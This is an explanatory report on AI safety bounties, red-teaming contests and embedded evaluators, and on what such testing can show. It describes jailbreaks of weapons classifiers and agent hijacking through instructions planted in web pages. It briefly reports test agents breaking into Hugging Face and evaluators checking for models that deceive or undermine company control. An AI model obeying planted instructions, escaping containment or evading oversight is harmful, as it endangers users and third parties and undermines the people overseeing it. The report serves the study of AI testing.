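Safety bounties were rare in July 2025, according to a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit. Google paid for reports of some forms of abuse, such as prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta paid only for reports of privacy and security problems. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no programme. OpenAI had given safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment. It opened its public bounty eight months after the comparison, so the entries for the other companies may also be out of date.

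Some developers also pay through contests that another company runs. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition that began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI. Contestants tried to take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it would read during a task, such as a web page or a forum post. They worked in simulated environments that Gray Swan monitored for signs of an agent breaking out. A person had to supervise each agent, and Gray Swan barred anyone who ignored an agent that misbehaved.

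Gray Swan's contests have attracted the kind of unlikely outsiders that the 2020 proposal was meant to reach. The best performer on its original platform, launched in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people joined the platform's online community. But Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates in response.

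An outside organiser can set the same test for several developers, which a company's own bounty cannot do. Gray Swan, one such organiser, also sells testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it is not fully independent of them. The Algorithmic Justice League raised the same objection to commercial bounty platforms.

| Programme | Target | Who may enter | Top reward | Disclosure terms |
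|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | Any informative problem with ChatGPT's outputs | The public | $500 in credits | Entries not published |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Eight forbidden questions on chemical weapons | The public | $20,000 | Anthropic's disclosure policy |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for weapons questions | Invited researchers | $25,000 | None announced |
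| Anthropic's cyber programme, from mid-2026 | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Security researchers | None announced | None announced |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company information, account abuse | The public | $7,500 (reported) | None announced |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty, permanent from July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of a biosafety challenge | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
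| Gray Swan's contest, October 2026 | Agents hijacked through planted instructions | The public | A share of $300,000 | Non-disclosure agreements for its separate private contests |

In 2023, Levermore recommended three bounty designs. Levermore's favourite was a public programme in which an independent body defines dangerous behaviour and pays up to $1 million to anyone who elicits it. Gray Swan's contest also has an outside organiser, but the developers fund it. The closed programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI look more like Levermore's third choice, in which trusted hunters test private systems. Levermore wanted a broad range of problems to qualify even in that design.

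### Why companies choose narrow targets

Narrow targets are easier to judge. Twitter's judges had to apply a complicated rubric in a hurry, whereas Anthropic's fixed list of questions let software grade the attempts of 339 people. Anthropic's staff still had to decide which of the four people who completed the list had used a universal method, but that was far less to judge than the 1,500 entries OpenAI's panel had in 2022.

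Companies also want findings they can act on. OpenAI will consider problems outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It excluded model safety in 2023 for a similar reason. Jailbreaks now meet that condition better than they used to, because a developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model behind it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic retrained a classifier in under three weeks. The new version blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

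A winning entry in a bounty on biological weapons may contain dangerous information and a working method for getting more of it, so companies have good reason to vet participants and restrict what they publish. Anthropic, though, said it admitted only invited people because a small programme lets staff respond quickly. Whatever the reason, people outside a closed programme learn only what the company decides to tell them.

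Companies also have their own uses for the results. Anthropic used the bounties to test the safeguards required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. The policy lets it release models with dangerous capabilities only if its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. In work published by Rethink Priorities in 2023, Levermore predicted that market forces would make companies work harder against misuse, where people turn a system to harmful ends, than against misalignment, where the system itself pursues ends its developer did not intend. Nearly every programme in the table pays for defeating safeguards or taking over agents. Only OpenAI's category for harmful agent actions clearly covers a system that goes wrong by itself.

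### What earns nothing

None of the programmes since 2022 lists bias among its targets. The ChatGPT Feedback Contest could have rewarded an example of bias, because its criteria covered harms in ordinary use. Under OpenAI's current rules, someone who showed that ChatGPT gave worse advice to one group would have to rely on the case-by-case exception, and would probably struggle to propose a discrete fix.

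Anthropic's security bounty, under rules updated in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The company asks people to email these problems to a separate address and mentions no payment. For security flaws, the rules promise an acknowledgement within three business days, a safe harbour, and support for researchers who want to publish, once the company has agreed to the timing. Someone who finds that a chatbot invents drug doses can report it, but without the incentive that the 2020 proposal was meant to create.

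Independent programmes fill only part of the gap. 0DIN takes reports about many companies' models but does not accept some kinds of jailbreak for particular systems, such as those concerning illegal drugs in Anthropic's browser agent or copyright violations in IBM's Granite models.

Companies can fairly reply that weapons and cyberattacks deserve the money first, and that paying for every bad answer would bring in more reports than their staff could handle. Google's frozen open-source bounty shows that the second danger is real. But companies could pay for portfolios, as the researcher disappointed by OpenAI's 2022 contest suggested, instead of paying for everything or only for jailbreaks and hijacked agents. That would cut the number of reports and make each one more informative. It would also help reveal bias, which usually becomes visible only when someone compares many outputs.

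## Can a bounty show whether a developer's claims are true?

In August 2024 a contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, came closer than any company's bounty has to putting the 2020 report's central argument into practice. The organisers paid people to show that a developer's written claims about its model were wrong. The model was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days, submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

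### Paying for corrections

A bounty can only test claims that a developer has made, so OLMo got a new model card for the contest. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The new card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and listed what a separate filter, WildGuard, should block. These claims were deliberately too ambitious, which gave the hackers plenty to attack.

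Most participants questioned OLMo through an interface that recorded every prompt and answer, so they could not hide the cases in which it behaved well. They then argued in reports that the answers contradicted the card. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner on safety, judged whether the problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. In AI Village's advice to entrants, *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel reduced these criteria to whether the report advanced an "understanding of safety". Entrants got paid if their reports led the panel to change the documentation. They could appeal to the organisers.

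The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review, typically because the entrant had found only one prompt that got past the filter, which everybody already knew was possible. A single failure does not contradict a claim about how a model usually behaves. To contradict such a claim, an entrant had to show that a whole class of prompts consistently got past the filter.

Many hackers were used to security bounties, where one working exploit is enough, and were frustrated that a single prompt was not enough here. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. By the end of the day, it had stopped paying for single jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks. He then learned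 to build systematic cases and earned $2,350 in all, nearly a third of the money paid.

Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that a card covering all common uses implied that OLMo could give legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily, and some of it was invented. The danger was real, because the AI Incident Database already contained two cases of lawyers filing court papers with precedents that a chatbot had made up. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice, but the Allen Institute had already ruled it out in another document, which the participants had not seen. The correction also did not change the model. A developer can make almost any false claim true by narrowing it, but this helps only people who read the documentation.

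Judging the reports took a lot of staff time. Panel members and volunteers in effect ran a help desk. They needed legal experts for some reports, and for others they had to work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. While processing reports, the panel also found that the contest's set-up was more permissive than it had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Safety claims therefore have to describe the whole system, because a small change in how its parts connect can make them false.

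The contest is good evidence that strangers can disprove a written claim and get a developer to correct it within days. It is weaker evidence about commercial developers, because the panel wanted to lose, while a company whose claims help sell its product has reasons to reject a report.

### What it means when nobody wins

One valid report can refute a claim. A search that finds nothing, like the one by the 183 testers of Anthropic's prototype classifiers, is harder to interpret. Suppose a flaw exists and each of n testers, working independently, would find it with probability p. Each tester misses it with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

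| Chance that one tester finds the flaw (p) | All 183 miss it | All 1,000 miss it | All 3,000 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

If 183 testers find nothing, that is fair evidence against a flaw that one person in a hundred would find, but almost no evidence against a flaw that one in a thousand would find. If 1,000 attackers later tried to break the system, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them found the rarer flaw, and that person could post it online for everybody else.

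The calculation should count only people who actually tried. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the prototype test as involving 405 invited red teamers. Using 405 instead of 183 would lower the calculated chance of missing a flaw that each person has a 1% chance of finding from 16% to under 2%.

Real testers are not independent either, because they read the same forums and try the same tricks. If the 183 people had only 20 different approaches between them, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of missing the flaw would be 82%. Automated testing has the same problem, because a thousand copies of one AI model may all overlook the same flaw.

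The value of p also depends on how long people are willing to look, so it isn't a fixed property of the flaw. The four people who got through all eight questions in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The earlier testers had spent about 16 hours each on average. The two tests used different classifiers and questions, so the comparison is rough, but many of the earlier testers may have stopped too soon. A higher reward gets people to look for longer, but someone who can sell a jailbreak on the black market for more than the bounty may never report it.

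Participants' access and the bounty's scope also limit what it can show. Someone who can use only the public product may miss a flaw that would be obvious from the training data. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks reveals little about narrow ones and nothing about bias.

### How Anthropic used its bounties as evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to make its safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its safeguards met this standard, which it took to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly.

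The bounties and the public challenge supplied much of the evidence. Very few people had completed the challenge, and the jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic also tested two versions against attacks from its earlier bounty. The version that had withstood 3,000 hours of attack blocked 93.1% of those earlier attacks, and the version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%.

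However, the people in those large tests had attacked different classifiers from the ones Anthropic was about to deploy. The new classifiers were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless questions, and Anthropic conceded that they might be less robust. The 98.3% is some reassurance, but it measures resistance to old attacks. Participants in a later bounty and other red teamers found several methods that worked against pre-release classifiers. Anthropic reported that most of the answers they extracted were badly degraded and that it had effective fixes. Its account of those tests omits how many people took part and for how long, so readers cannot repeat the calculation above.

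Outsiders could check some of this. Anyone could enter the February challenge, and the company published its results and many of the limitations. But the public version of the report is redacted, and the full threat models, which describe how an attacker might use the model, are internal. Outsiders could also test Anthropic's prediction that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. A researcher could monitor forums and test any jailbreaks that appeared, but might be banned for asking a chatbot about weapons.

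Anthropic also promised to look for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, and to monitor how many people were actively testing. Both checks help in judging how much it means when a bounty turns up no jailbreaks.

### Secrecy, slow repairs and dangerous tests

A bounty can reduce what the public learns. In the study for Rethink Priorities, Levermore worried that people might sell an alarming conversation to the developer instead of posting it online. In early 2023, users published disturbing exchanges with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Akash Wasil, whom Levermore consulted, argued that publishing these exchanges did very little harm and got policymakers to talk to AI safety researchers. A bounty with a non-disclosure agreement could have kept the exchanges from the public.

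Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting weapons advice from a model. Levermore proposed publishing submissions by default, removing hazardous details and publicly justifying anything withheld. The organisers should announce this policy beforehand, because a developer has an incentive to choose secrecy once it has seen the results. Levermore also thought bounties were more likely to lead to disclosure than audits or red teaming, because participants have fewer ties to the company. That holds for open contests, but much less for programmes that vet applicants and make them sign agreements.

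Levermore also expected safety bounties to work less well than security bounties because many faults in AI models can't be fixed until a later version. Filters can be fixed sooner. In one experiment, Anthropic had a model generate variations on known jailbreaks and retrained a classifier on them, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although testing and deployment could take days. Refusals of harmless questions also increased, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. When a fault is in the model itself, an accurate warning may be all a developer can offer at first, as with OLMo's legal advice.

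Testing may become more dangerous as models improve. A hunter who tries to make an agent copy itself across the internet might succeed, and is unlikely to be able to contain it as well as a professional laboratory could. Even laboratories can fail to contain agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that well-resourced criminals would find dangerous abilities anyway, so it was better for well-meaning people to find them first. This argument is stronger for bounties on jailbreaks, which criminals already look for, than for bounties on experiments in which the test itself could do the damage. Levermore recommended reviewing the risk every year and stopping public bounties if they became too dangerous.

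### Testers without pay or protection

Bounty hunters do the work first and learn later whether they will be paid. Fewer than 1% of the accounts on HackerOne had ever earned a cash prize, according to figures Rethink Priorities published, while the 22 most successful had each made more than $1 million. Many of the unpaid accounts may belong to people who never tried seriously, and HackerOne's surveys found that learning new skills motivated its users more than money. But a company still benefits from unsuccessful searches, because they make its safeguards look stronger.

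Anthropic calculated that its top reward, which the safeguards report puts at $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. That rate assumes the hunter is certain to win. A hunter with a one in ten chance could expect $52 an hour on average, and would most likely get nothing. Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR AI, suggested to Levermore that hunters first propose a problem to investigate, such as a model flattering men more than women, and that the organiser then commit to a price for a convincing demonstration. Hunters would still risk finding nothing, but they would know that they would be paid for a successful result. OLMo's $50 payments served a similar purpose, since the security engineer would probably have given up without them.

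A developer can ban or sue testers who work outside its programme. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and others, calls for legal and technical protection for good-faith research. McGregor, Longpre and colleagues support such protection even where a developer runs no bounty, and argue that the lack of it has stifled testing that the public needs.

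If a developer worries that people caught seeking weapons advice will claim to be researchers, it could protect only those who follow published rules and report their findings privately. Without some promise of protection, a company controls who may check its claims as well as who gets paid. A lack of critical reports is then weaker evidence that the claims are true, because some people who could have written one may have decided not to look.

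### Reports written by AI

Bug bounties now attract AI-generated reports as well as human ones. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for OpenAI and others, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. Google saw the same problem months before it froze its open-source bounty. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, while others identified real coding errors that had little effect on security. Google asked for stronger proof in March but still froze the bounty. It plans to give an update on a new format in early 2027, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends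 Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

Valid reports can also overwhelm a programme. HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had sped up reporting so much that recipients could not review and fix every flaw (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026).

GitHub (2026), the software-hosting company, restricted its programme instead of closing it. In July it created a permanent invitation-only tier that pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. People without a track record get up to four submissions to prove themselves. These restrictions are a reasonable way to protect the staff, and a newcomer with one real discovery can still report it. But the 2020 proposal relied on people whom no company would have thought to invite, and limiting submissions by reputation puts them at a disadvantage.

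Developers could use complete logs to check reports about AI models, as the OLMo contest did. Its logs let the panel catch reports that did not match their own data. McGregor and colleagues also wanted a tool for labeling each answer as safe or unsafe, so that reviewers could check a claimed failure rate without reading a long written explanation.

### From one company's inbox to everyone else

A bounty finding helps other developers only if it is shared outside the company that paid for it. The OLMo contest mostly drew on shared incident reports rather than adding to them. The panel advised entrants to look through the AI Incident Database for past harms and show that OLMo could repeat them. Levermore proposed that developers add bounty findings to the database, with dangerous details removed, so that researchers, journalists and policymakers could use the findings.

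McGregor and colleagues wanted a public record of AI flaws modelled on the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists software security flaws. In 2024 they saw no established culture of disclosing AI flaws outside their own event. A separate record makes sense because a flaw found in a test has not necessarily hurt anyone, so it may not belong in a database of harms. A public record would also save the next developer from paying to find the same flaw.

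### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which addresses several weaknesses of bounties. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about safety is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so the evaluators will examine it privately and publish their conclusions. This is close to the role the 2020 report proposed for third-party auditors. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

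OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with narrower tasks for its assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A bounty hunter bound by a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to do that.

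Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks. A model might cause harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. These arguments apply to most bounties too. For example, someone prompting a public chatbot can't find out whether the developer monitors all its internal agents.

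Embedded evaluators also have weaknesses, because there are few of them and they need the company's permission to be there. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the scheme fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, or settled who should fund them.

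Bounties and embedded evaluations could support each other. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. When a developer cites a bounty as evidence for a claim, an evaluator with access to the records could find out how many people made a serious attempt, how long they spent, what they reported and whether the fixes worked.
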